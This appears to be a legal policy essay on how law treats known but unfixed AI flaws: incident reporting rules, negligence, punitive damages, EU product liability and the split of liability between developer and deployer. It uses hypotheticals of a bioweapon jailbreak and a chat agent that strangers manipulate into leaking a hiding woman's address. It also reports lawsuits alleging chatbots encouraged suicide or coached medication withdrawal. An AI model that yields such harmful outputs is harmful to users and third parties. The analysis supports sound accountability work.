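The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, such as phones and installed software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. They send the reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

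Exploitation here means use by a malicious actor. The law's preamble expressly exempts flaws found in good-faith testing, though manufacturers may report them voluntarily. The law probably does not cover a chat agent that customers reach only through a website, but it might cover a phone app containing the same agent.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matters more for the retailer. If a stranger gets a real customer's address, the retailer has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put the customer at risk. If the risk is high, as it is for a woman hiding from a former partner, the retailer must also tell the customer without undue delay. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches. Most US states' breach laws would not cover the leak, since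 they protect data such as Social Security numbers and bank details, and usually not a name and address alone.

### One unfixed flaw against every duty

Suppose on 10 February 2027 the developer of the retailer's model finds a jailbreak that produces detailed help with a biological weapon. It works once in 500 attempts. The developer adds filters that block most of the successful attempts, and releases the model on 1 March without fixing the rest. Nobody outside the company has used the jailbreak. The developer is large and has signed the Code.

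| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover the jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 55 and Code: incidents | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious harm or a serious cyber breach involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No, because nothing has happened |
| Code: Model Report | Signatories | Release, or news that undermines the safety argument | By release; updates within 5 business days of approval | AI Office | Yes |
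| AI Act Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | No |
| SB 53: incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | No, because the model has neither caused harm nor deceived its developer |
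| SB 53: summaries | Those with revenue above $500 million | Release; internal use | At release; about every 3 months | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Perhaps, in general terms |
| RAISE Act: incidents | Large developers | Much as in SB 53 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Active exploitation or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | No, because no attacker has used it |
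| GDPR | Whoever controls the personal data | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | No |

The Model Report is the only reliable way a government learns of the jailbreak, and it goes to one regulator in Brussels. The US government might find the jailbreak in its own tests, or the developer might choose to mention it, but no federal law requires the developer to report it.

If somebody uses the jailbreak to hurt people on 1 September, the incident duties can begin only then, 203 days after the developer found the jailbreak, and a small attack might not trigger them in California or New York. Similarly, nobody has to report the retailer's address leak to a government until a real address gets out.

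Lawmakers have good reasons to tie reporting duties to incidents rather than flaws. An incident has a date and usually a victim, so a regulator can later check whether the company reported it. Flaws are a matter of degree, and nearly every model has some prompt that gets past its safeguards.

Most proposals for reform keep this approach. LawAI, a legal research institute, responded to the escapes of AI agents in 2026 by calling for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate. De Mooy mentions a bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries but deliberately leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a system. Such reforms would help governments learn from harm, but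 they would not have brought the jailbreak to anyone's attention in February.

### How product law treats a defect that has hurt nobody

The duty to report begins earlier under American consumer-product law. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report a product on the market once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

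The company must send the report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. If it isn't sure whether it has to report, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. It doesn't have to wait for an injury, and it may deny in the report that the product is defective. The law restricts what the Commission may publish from these reports. Knowingly failing to report can cost a company up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

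Car makers must similarly report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. This duty already applies to software. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its experimental driving software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crash or injury, and it removed the feature with an update.

If the consumer-product rule applied to the biological jailbreak, the report would be due by 2 March, the day after release. A flaw that the developer fixed before release would need no report, because the rule covers only products that have reached the market. This limit would suit AI well because it gives developers a reason to fix flaws early and doesn't punish them for finding flaws.

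The comparison is weaker where the harm depends on someone committing a crime. In 2023, several state attorneys general called for a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars that thieves could start with a USB cable. The federal road safety agency declined to treat the weakness as a safety defect because the danger came from criminal conduct. The same objection could be made to reporting jailbreaks. A reporting duty for AI would have to cover foreseeable misuse explicitly, or developers could argue that it excludes their most dangerous flaws because the harm would result from someone else's crime.

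### Would a similar duty work for AI?

*Over-reporting* is the most obvious drawback. If companies can be punished for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, their lawyers will advise them to report everything. How much this matters depends on who has to report. If 15 developers each reported 50 flaws a year and a reviewer spent three days on each, the work would occupy about ten people. If 10,000 deployers each reported five, it would occupy about 680. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. A duty on the largest developers is therefore manageable, but extending it to every retailer with a chatbot would produce so many reports that reviewers would struggle to find the serious ones.

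*Leaks* are a more serious worry, because an office that collects unfixed flaws is a valuable target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they took anything. Governments may also want to use the flaws themselves. In 2023, more than 50 security experts warned the EU of both dangers in an open letter about the Cyber Resilience Act, although that law requires reports only of flaws that attackers already exploit. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and Western analysts believe that its intelligence services benefit from these reports.

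A regulator deciding whether to act on a jailbreak needs to know what it produces, which versions of the model it affects, how often it works and who accepted the risk. The developer can leave the exact prompts out of the report and show them to a cleared official on request. Reports should go to an agency that doesn't carry out hacking operations, which rules out the NSA. In the United States, CAISI would be a better choice, provided Congress gave it clear authority and secure systems.

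A company that must report whatever it knows can avoid reports by not looking for flaws, and this is the drawback of reporting duties that most directly threatens adversarial testing. Product law partly deals with this by treating companies as knowing what a reasonably careful company would have known. That standard works poorly for AI until people agree on how much testing is reasonable. Article 55 of the EU AI Act handles the problem better by requiring adversarial testing from the developers that also have to report. An American reporting duty without a testing duty might well leave the government knowing less.

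On balance, a narrow reporting duty looks justified. It would apply to the largest developers and to flaws that could realistically contribute to death, serious injury or very large losses. Developers would report such a flaw if it was still unfixed at release, or within ten working days of confirming it in a model already in use. As in the EU's Code, a report would not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Code's signatories already put much of this material in the Model Reports they prepare for Brussels, so their extra paperwork would be modest.

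This duty would not cover the retailer, even though its leak could lead someone to a woman in hiding. It makes more sense to require deployers to tell the developer, who can warn others using the same model. Similarly, from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component.

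## What the law makes of a flaw that was known and not fixed

A flaw that no government hears about can still come out in court once it has hurt someone. Suppose the woman in hiding sues the retailer after its agent gives her former partner her new address and he attacks her. Suppose also that the retailer built the model itself, so it can't pass any blame to another company. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, her lawyers get the contractor's report and the signed risk acceptance, which clearly show that the retailer knew about the leak.

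In the United States, she has three main routes to compensation, and she can ask for punitive damages on top:

| Claim | What she must show | How the retailer's knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The retailer did not take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | It makes the harm foreseeable and shows that the retailer had a chance to act |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | It isn't essential, but the retailer's own documents may describe the safer design |
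| Failure to warn | The retailer knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning | It is often the main evidence |
| Punitive damages | The retailer consciously disregarded probable injury | It is essential |

### Negligence and the price of a fix

Knowing about a risk can help create a duty of care. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes a federal court's reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after using the company's chatbots. Her complaint alleged that the defendants knew of the risks and released the product anyway. The court held that, if this was true, they had to reduce the risk or make sure that someone took sufficient precautions.

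To decide how much precaution is enough, judges and law professors often use a formula from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

If an agent holds 2 million conversations a month and fails in 1 of every 50,000, it fails 40 times a month. At $5,000 of harm per failure, that is $200,000 of harm a month. A $150,000 fix that prevents every failure is worth making even if the company has to pay for it every month. If the company only has to pay once, the fix covers its cost in about three weeks. A fix that costs $150,000 a month but prevents only 70% of failures isn't worth the money, because it prevents $140,000 of harm a month.

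In practice, the company has to estimate the failure rate. If it saw one failure in 50,000 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000. The monthly harm could be from about $5,000 to $1.1 million. On the same monthly basis, the fix might cost 30 times as much as it saves, or save seven times its cost. The fix breaks even at 30 failures a month, or about 1 in 67,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the company would need about 200,000 conversations without a failure to show that its rate is below the break-even rate.

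Going by the most likely rate can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the engineers see an 80% chance that the rate is 1 in 200,000, which means $50,000 of harm a month, and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, which means $1 million. The average harm is $240,000 a month, so the company should pay for the fix, even though it would leave the flaw alone if it considered only the most likely rate. Learning the true rate would be worth up to $80,000 in the first month, because the company could skip the fix if the rate were low. A careful company would often pay for more testing before it decides.

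The size of the loss is usually even harder to estimate. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a $10 million injury, that alone adds $1,000 to the average harm per failure. Juries rarely work through the formula. They decide whether the company behaved reasonably, and lawyers can use the arithmetic to argue that point.

It would do the retailer little good to argue that the attacker, not the agent, caused the injury. OpenAI makes a similar argument in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). But a crime generally doesn't excuse a careless company if that crime was the risk that called for care. In its severity rating, the retailer named an attack on a woman in hiding as the worst harm it could realistically expect.

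### A safer design, or a warning

American courts once held manufacturers liable for bad designs even if they had been careful, a rule called strict liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the Third Restatement, the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance for judges, moved design defects to a test closer to negligence, which weighs risks against benefits. The claimant normally has to point to a reasonable alternative design, although courts in some states also consider how safe consumers expect a product to be.

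For the address leak, the claimant can rely on the retailer's risk acceptance, which names the safer design and the date by which the retailer could finish it. The retailer can answer that two months was too long to wait, but its note also mentions turning off address lookup in the meantime.

This test is harder to apply to flaws with no known fix. Nobody can offer a design that resists every jailbreak, so the claimant has to argue for more filters, less access or no release. A suit filed in October over the death of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, alleges that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. It also cites OpenAI's rulebook for its models, which treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The family argues from this that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed",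 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could set firm limits, but weaker evidence that one would have been reasonable here. A ban on reproducing song lyrics does users little harm. But more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and a ban on all prescription advice would deny many of them useful answers. A narrower limit, such as never helping anyone hide a medication change from their doctor, would be easier to defend.

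A failure-to-warn claim depends more directly on what the company knew. A general notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't warn the woman that a stranger might get her address from the agent. A clear notice with a way to remove her address might have saved her, since someone in hiding would probably have used it. Even a good warning normally doesn't excuse a dangerous design when a safer one was practical, and it doesn't protect people who never see it.

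### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. The classic case on a flaw known from testing is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, permanent burns.

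When Ford crash-tested the design, rear impacts at 21 miles per hour drove the fuel tank into the parts in front of it and punctured the tank. Versions with a rubber bladder in the tank or a stronger rear structure passed similar tests. The individual fixes cost between $1.80 and $10 a car, and a combination costing $15.30 would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results reached the executives who approved the car. At a product meeting in April 1971, Ford discussed a report on how much it would save by putting off the fixes.

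The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. It found substantial evidence that Ford had acted in "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury.

Ford objected that nearly every design decision disregards some possible injury, since a safer design is almost always available. The court agreed that the rule should refer to probable, not possible, injury, but found that the wording had not misled the jury. The distinction matters for AI because a failure in 1 of 50,000 conversations is very unlikely in any one conversation but practically certain over 2 million. The court spoke of injury to "members of the consuming public", not to the buyer of a particular car, so a company probably can't defend itself by citing a low failure rate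 per conversation.

Who knew about the flaw also matters. Ford pointed out that two of its engineers had known of the defect but had no power to change the design. This didn't help Ford, because the managers who made the decision also knew. At the retailer, the executive responsible for the database signed the risk acceptance, so nobody could claim that management didn't know.

A signed risk acceptance might invite punitive damages if it records only that the retailer accepted the risk. The fuller note, with a limit on questions, daily checks by security staff and a date for the rebuild, is evidence that the retailer took the danger seriously. A jury could still find those measures inadequate and award compensation, but conscious disregard would be much harder to prove.

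Punitive awards are also harder to win and keep than they were in 1981. California now requires clear and convincing evidence. In 2003, the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The jury awarded Grimshaw punitive damages of about 50 times his compensation, which were then reduced to about 1.4 times.

This case is in some tension with Hand's formula. The court condemned Ford for weighing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", yet under the formula companies compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The two are easier to reconcile because the formula counts the victims' losses in full, whereas the report at Ford's April 1971 meeting dealt with what Ford would save. A retailer makes Ford's mistake if it records only the cost of 400 extra telephone calls a day and leaves out what could happen to the woman.

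### The new EU directive

In the European Union, the claimant doesn't need to prove that the company knew about the flaw. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. If the retailer launches its agent in March 2027, the new rules apply.

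The directive counts software as a product, including, according to its preamble, software people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Customers are probably entitled to expect that a shop's chat agent won't give their addresses to strangers, even once in 500 attempts.

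Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A leaked address alone does not qualify, though the GDPR offers a separate claim. If the leak leads to an attack, the directive covers the injury, and the attacker's role does not reduce what the retailer owes.

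Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The retailer runs its agent on its own systems and can change it at any time, so it stays responsible for flaws that appear later. However, the old version isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

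Test reports matter mainly as evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, as long as the disclosure is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

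A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and in the manufacturer's control. Its own ignorance is not enough, so not having tested is no excuse. Prompt injection has been so widely described that the defence would rarely work there, and a contractor's report of the very flaw would defeat it. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

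The company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. Claims expire three years after the victim learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally after ten years in any case. The directive provides for compensation, not punishment, so an EU company that knew about a flaw might not pay the victim any more than one that didn't.

### What US courts have done so far

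American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. Most rulings have decided only whether a case may continue, and at that stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true.

| Case | Complaint | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot's design contributed to a teenager's suicide | Claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; later settled |
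| *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* | Social media companies designed addictive apps | Jury found for the plaintiff in March 2026; trial judge let the verdict stand in June |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | California court coordinated 12 suits in February 2026; more filed since |
| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Federal judge let it continue in April 2026 beside a related state case |
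| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google's AI falsely accused a commentator of crimes | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT practised law without a licence | Filed in March 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting suits | ChatGPT contributed to a mass shooting | OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended suits in November 2026 |
| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

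The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from its ideas or expressions. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". McWaters and Stubblefield read this as a ruling that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question was still open when the case settled. Mondaq's more cautious reading seems better, since one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

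The address leak would fit the judge's distinction well, because the complaint is that the retailer let the agent open the wrong records, not that the agent expressed an objectionable idea.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product, and in the coordinated California cases it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It repeated the argument in the Florida State suits, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that it also asked the court to dismiss the amended versions. If courts agree, design defect claims may fail, but negligence claims can continue, as they did against social media platforms in California. A court there ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products for this purpose but let the negligence claims proceed, and this year a jury found Meta and YouTube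 negligent. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, describes the verdict as product liability logic applied to algorithms, which is fair, although the jury's finding was negligence.

In June, the judge in that case refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on the platform, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, therefore didn't bar the claim, and neither did the First Amendment. Meta expects to win on appeal. A chatbot company would find it even harder to rely on Section 230, because its own model writes the answers.

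The coordinated ChatGPT cases are likely to test these questions most directly. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the order coordinating them, does not decide who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for that order, which described eight of the suits. Five concerned deaths, including those of two teenagers. In four, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI was automatically negligent because it had broken a criminal law against aiding suicide. If a statute required specific safety tests, victims might use the same argument against a company that skipped them.

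A partial safeguard can help both sides in court, as in one of these cases, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. In its defence, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to people and services that could help, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Those referrals are evidence of care, but also evidence that the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept the conversation going.

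Other rulings offer less guidance on known flaws. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a decision that two estates could sue over the same events in different courts. In *Starbuck*, a defamation suit over Google's AI, Delaware's rules required only that the alleged facts be conceivable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that the complaint relied partly on a statement by the AI that it had shown false claims about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people. At trial, a figure from a model accused of making things up should count for very little.

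The kind of injury can also decide a case. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed an addictive product, because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. A customer whose address leaked but who came to no harm would probably lose there too.

The state attorneys general avoid some of these obstacles by using consumer protection law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits over the gap between ChatGPT's marketing and its design. What the company knew matters because it can make an optimistic advertisement deceptive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite whistleblowers to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and accuse it of releasing models with too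 little safety testing. So a company can be accused over dangers it should have known about if it tests, or over too little testing if it doesn't.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Some lawyers think AI companies should be liable for harm even if they were careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI with blasting and handling nuclear waste. Courts call such activities ultrahazardous because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Whoever carries them out is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the harm regardless of the precautions they took. Porcaro argues that the hacking ability of leading models fits this description, since no safeguard is perfect. Under strict liability, jurors would also not have to decide what careful AI research looks like.

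Negligence and strict liability often lead to the same decision about a fix, but they differ in who pays for the harm. If the agent above fails in 1 of 100,000 conversations, it does $100,000 of harm a month. If a fix would cost $150,000 a month, a sensible company leaves the flaw in place under either rule. The victims bear the $100,000 under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. Strict liability seems fairer to the victims, and it gives the company a reason to look for a cheaper fix or use the agent less.

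Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. American courts also generally reserve the ultrahazardous rule for activities that are not in common use, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult every week. Testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards off is a much better candidate for the rule.

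Applying strict liability to every failed safeguard could backfire. American law already imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a particular item departs from its intended design. A filter is designed to stop harmful answers, so read literally, this rule would treat every harmful answer that gets through as a defect, however good the filter. Companies might then reduce their legal risk by promising less protection or adding none.

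Negligence may also be easier to prove than its critics fear. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out in the same Axios article that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without understanding the software. A court could probably do the same when an agent gives someone's address to a stranger. For most released products, a negligence rule that allows such inferences seems good enough, provided companies can't benefit from staying ignorant of flaws. Neither rule does much to deter catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard losses too large for their company to pay, as the Hyperdimensional essay notes.

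### Why a company may prefer not to look

A thorough test produces many records. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn that a claimant may use these records to show that a company knew of a flaw and did too little about it, which gives companies a reason not to document their tests.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has a flaw that will do $2 million of harm. A test costing $50,000 would find it, and a fix would cost $300,000. Testing, and fixing when necessary, costs $80,000 on average and prevents $200,000 of expected harm, so the company ought to test. But if victims of an untested product can prove their case only 30% of the time, a company that doesn't test expects to pay $60,000 in damages, which is $20,000 less than it would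 spend on testing and fixing.

Monitoring users' chats raises the same problem. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If such a duty applied only to companies that monitor chats for danger, some would stop monitoring them.

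#### Keeping the results privileged

Lawyers usually rely on attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications made for legal advice from the other side. Eichen and colleagues think it would probably cover red teaming that a lawyer directs in order to give legal advice, but no court had ruled on this when they wrote. Most courts look at the main purpose. Testing whether a hiring tool discriminates against a protected group has an obvious legal purpose, but a general search for flaws before launch looks like ordinary business.

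One proposal is for an AI company to run two separate tests, much as the retailer Target ran two investigations after a data breach. One Target team investigated for business reasons and another for the company's outside lawyers, and the court protected the second team's work from disclosure. An AI company would likewise use different testers for each test, with outside lawyers hiring and directing the legal team.

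Privilege protects communications but not the facts they describe. If a privileged report describes the address leak, lawyers can still question the retailer's staff about the leak under oath, and the report's privilege doesn't cover the database logs. Courts also don't let a company show a jury its favourable test results while using privilege to withhold the rest.

Keeping privilege can also make the product less safe. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to share results only with employees who need them for the legal issue, and to tell regulators and the public as little as possible. That is reasonable legal advice, but engineers need the details to fix the flaw, other companies need a warning, and signatories of the EU's Code must give regulators their relevant results. In Europe, a company that withholds documents a court has ordered it to disclose may also face a presumption that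 its product is defective. Privilege is best kept for the lawyers' assessment of the company's legal position, while the contractor's findings should go to the people who can act on them.

Using AI tools for legal work makes it less certain that the work will be protected from disclosure. In February 2026, the federal judge in *United States v. Heppner* refused to protect strategy memos that a fraud defendant had written with the public version of Claude before hiring a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green contrasts this with *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which judges protected AI-assisted work by people representing themselves. None of the three cases concerned red teaming, but a legal team that wants its analysis protected should have a lawyer direct the work and check the AI tool's confidentiality terms.

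#### Liability for what a company should have known

Negligence and failure-to-warn claims already cover risks that a careful company would have discovered. In the example above, suppose courts apply this rule firmly enough that victims of an untested product win 80% of the time. Not testing then costs the company $160,000 on average, twice as much as testing and fixing. Strict liability raises that cost to $200,000, because the company pays for all the harm whether or not it tested.

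As with reporting duties, the difficulty is that people don't yet agree on how much testing is reasonable. Any competent tester would try to get a customer-service agent to reveal someone's address, so a retailer that missed that flaw has no good excuse. A jailbreak that takes a specialist team weeks to find is a harder case. Published testing practices help, since a claimant can compare a company's test with what others in the industry do.

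This reply is also incomplete in the United States, where punitive damages generally depend on what the company actually knew, so a company can still benefit from not knowing about a flaw. Courts can partly fix this by treating a manager who deliberately avoids a test as if the manager knew the result.

#### Protecting companies that test and act

In US federal court, a claimant generally can't use a fix made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. The rule doesn't cover tests from before the accident. Most US states also keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice suits, so that doctors will speak frankly. Protecting AI test results in the same way would encourage candid testing, but it would also hide evidence like the crash tests in *Grimshaw*, without which the plaintiffs might never have shown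 what Ford's managers knew.

The Hyperdimensional essay considers another approach, giving companies that follow industry best practice a safe harbour from liability. A company could still depart from best practice and rely on its insurance. The main concern it raises is that courts would gradually weaken the protection. A bigger problem at present is that best practice for AI testing is vague and changes quickly, so a company might gain immunity with a test that proves very little, leaving its victims without compensation.

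A narrower protection would limit only punitive damages. To qualify, a company would have to run a test suited to the risk, record what it found, reduce the danger straight away, warn the people affected and fix the flaw by a stated date. The woman would still be paid for her injuries, and her lawyers would still get the contractor's report. The court in *Grimshaw* considered punitive damages the most effective protection against defective mass-produced goods, so limiting them would weaken that protection, though probably only slightly, because a company that had done all this could rarely be said to have consciously disregarded the danger. The main benefit would be to give nervous legal departments the certainty they need before they approve a test.

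## Dividing liability between developer and deployer

The retailer in the last section built its own model. Most retailers would rent one from a developer, and the woman in hiding could then sue both companies. The developer supplied a model whose instructions strangers can override through conversation, and the retailer gave that model access to every customer's address. A court may have to decide how much she can collect from each company, and how the two should then divide the damages between them.

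### Who should bear the loss

The most obvious reason to hold a company liable for a flaw is that it knew about the flaw and had a chance to act. But each company may know only part of the danger. The developer knows how often strangers can get the model to do what it should refuse, while the retailer knows that some of its customers may be hiding from someone.

Another test is who could have avoided the loss most cheaply. Suppose the leak has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million injury, an expected loss of $500,000. The retailer could prevent it by turning off address lookup for 60 days while it rebuilds the agent, which would add 400 phone calls a day at $5 each, or $120,000 in total. The developer could prevent it by retraining the model for $450,000. The retailer's precaution is much cheaper, so a good rule would give the retailer a reason to take it.

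A fixed split of liability can leave neither company with a financial reason to prevent harm. If developers always paid 80% and deployers 20%, the retailer would expect to pay $100,000, which is less than the $120,000 cost of the calls. The developer would expect to pay $400,000, which is less than the cost of retraining. Neither would act, although the calls would have prevented $500,000 of harm. The shares should therefore depend on what each company did.

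The cheapest precaution also depends on how many deployers the flaw affects. Four retailers would together spend $480,000 on telephone calls, so having the developer retrain the model once would be cheaper. If the developer can fix a flaw that affects hundreds of products, it is usually the right company to do so.

If liability follows control over the use, most of it falls on the retailer, which chose the task, wrote the instructions and decided what the agent could look up. A developer that hosts the model also keeps some control, because it can update the model or cut off a customer.

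Profit is a weaker guide to dividing the loss between the two companies, since both make money from the agent, though that is a good reason to charge them and not the woman. Ability to pay matters a great deal to her but has nothing to do with fault. If courts looked only at who had money, a careless shop could leave a rich developer to pay for everything. It seems best to let ability to pay influence whom she can collect from, and to let knowledge, control and the cost of precautions decide how the companies then divide the loss.

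Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses economics to reach a similar position. His examples include a patient whose doctor relies on an AI system to read a scan and a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Neither chose to use AI and neither could have avoided the harm by being more careful, so Herbosch would let them claim against both developer and deployer. The more the deployer knew about the system's limits, the larger its share of the liability would be, which would give the developer a reason to explain those limits.

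In theory, the developer and deployer could agree on the cheapest precaution under any liability rule. Herbosch doubts this works for AI, because developers can't fully predict their own systems and so can't fully inform their customers. He also warns that AI can benefit people who never pay for it, so making companies pay for all of the harm might discourage useful products. He proposes covering part of the loss through insurance schemes or subsidies, which is better than leaving it with the patient.

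The weakness of this approach is that a deployer may know about a danger but be unable to do anything about it. A developer could send a small shop a precise account of a flaw that the shop can't mitigate. The deployer's share of liability should rise only when it has both the information and a practical way to act on it, even if that means switching off a feature.

### The default rules in the United States

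The rules for dividing liability come mostly from state law, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible. A company that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the others through a claim for *contribution*.

Many states have limited joint liability. Florida has largely abolished it in negligence cases, and Texas generally keeps it only for defendants more than 50% responsible. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each normally pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain.

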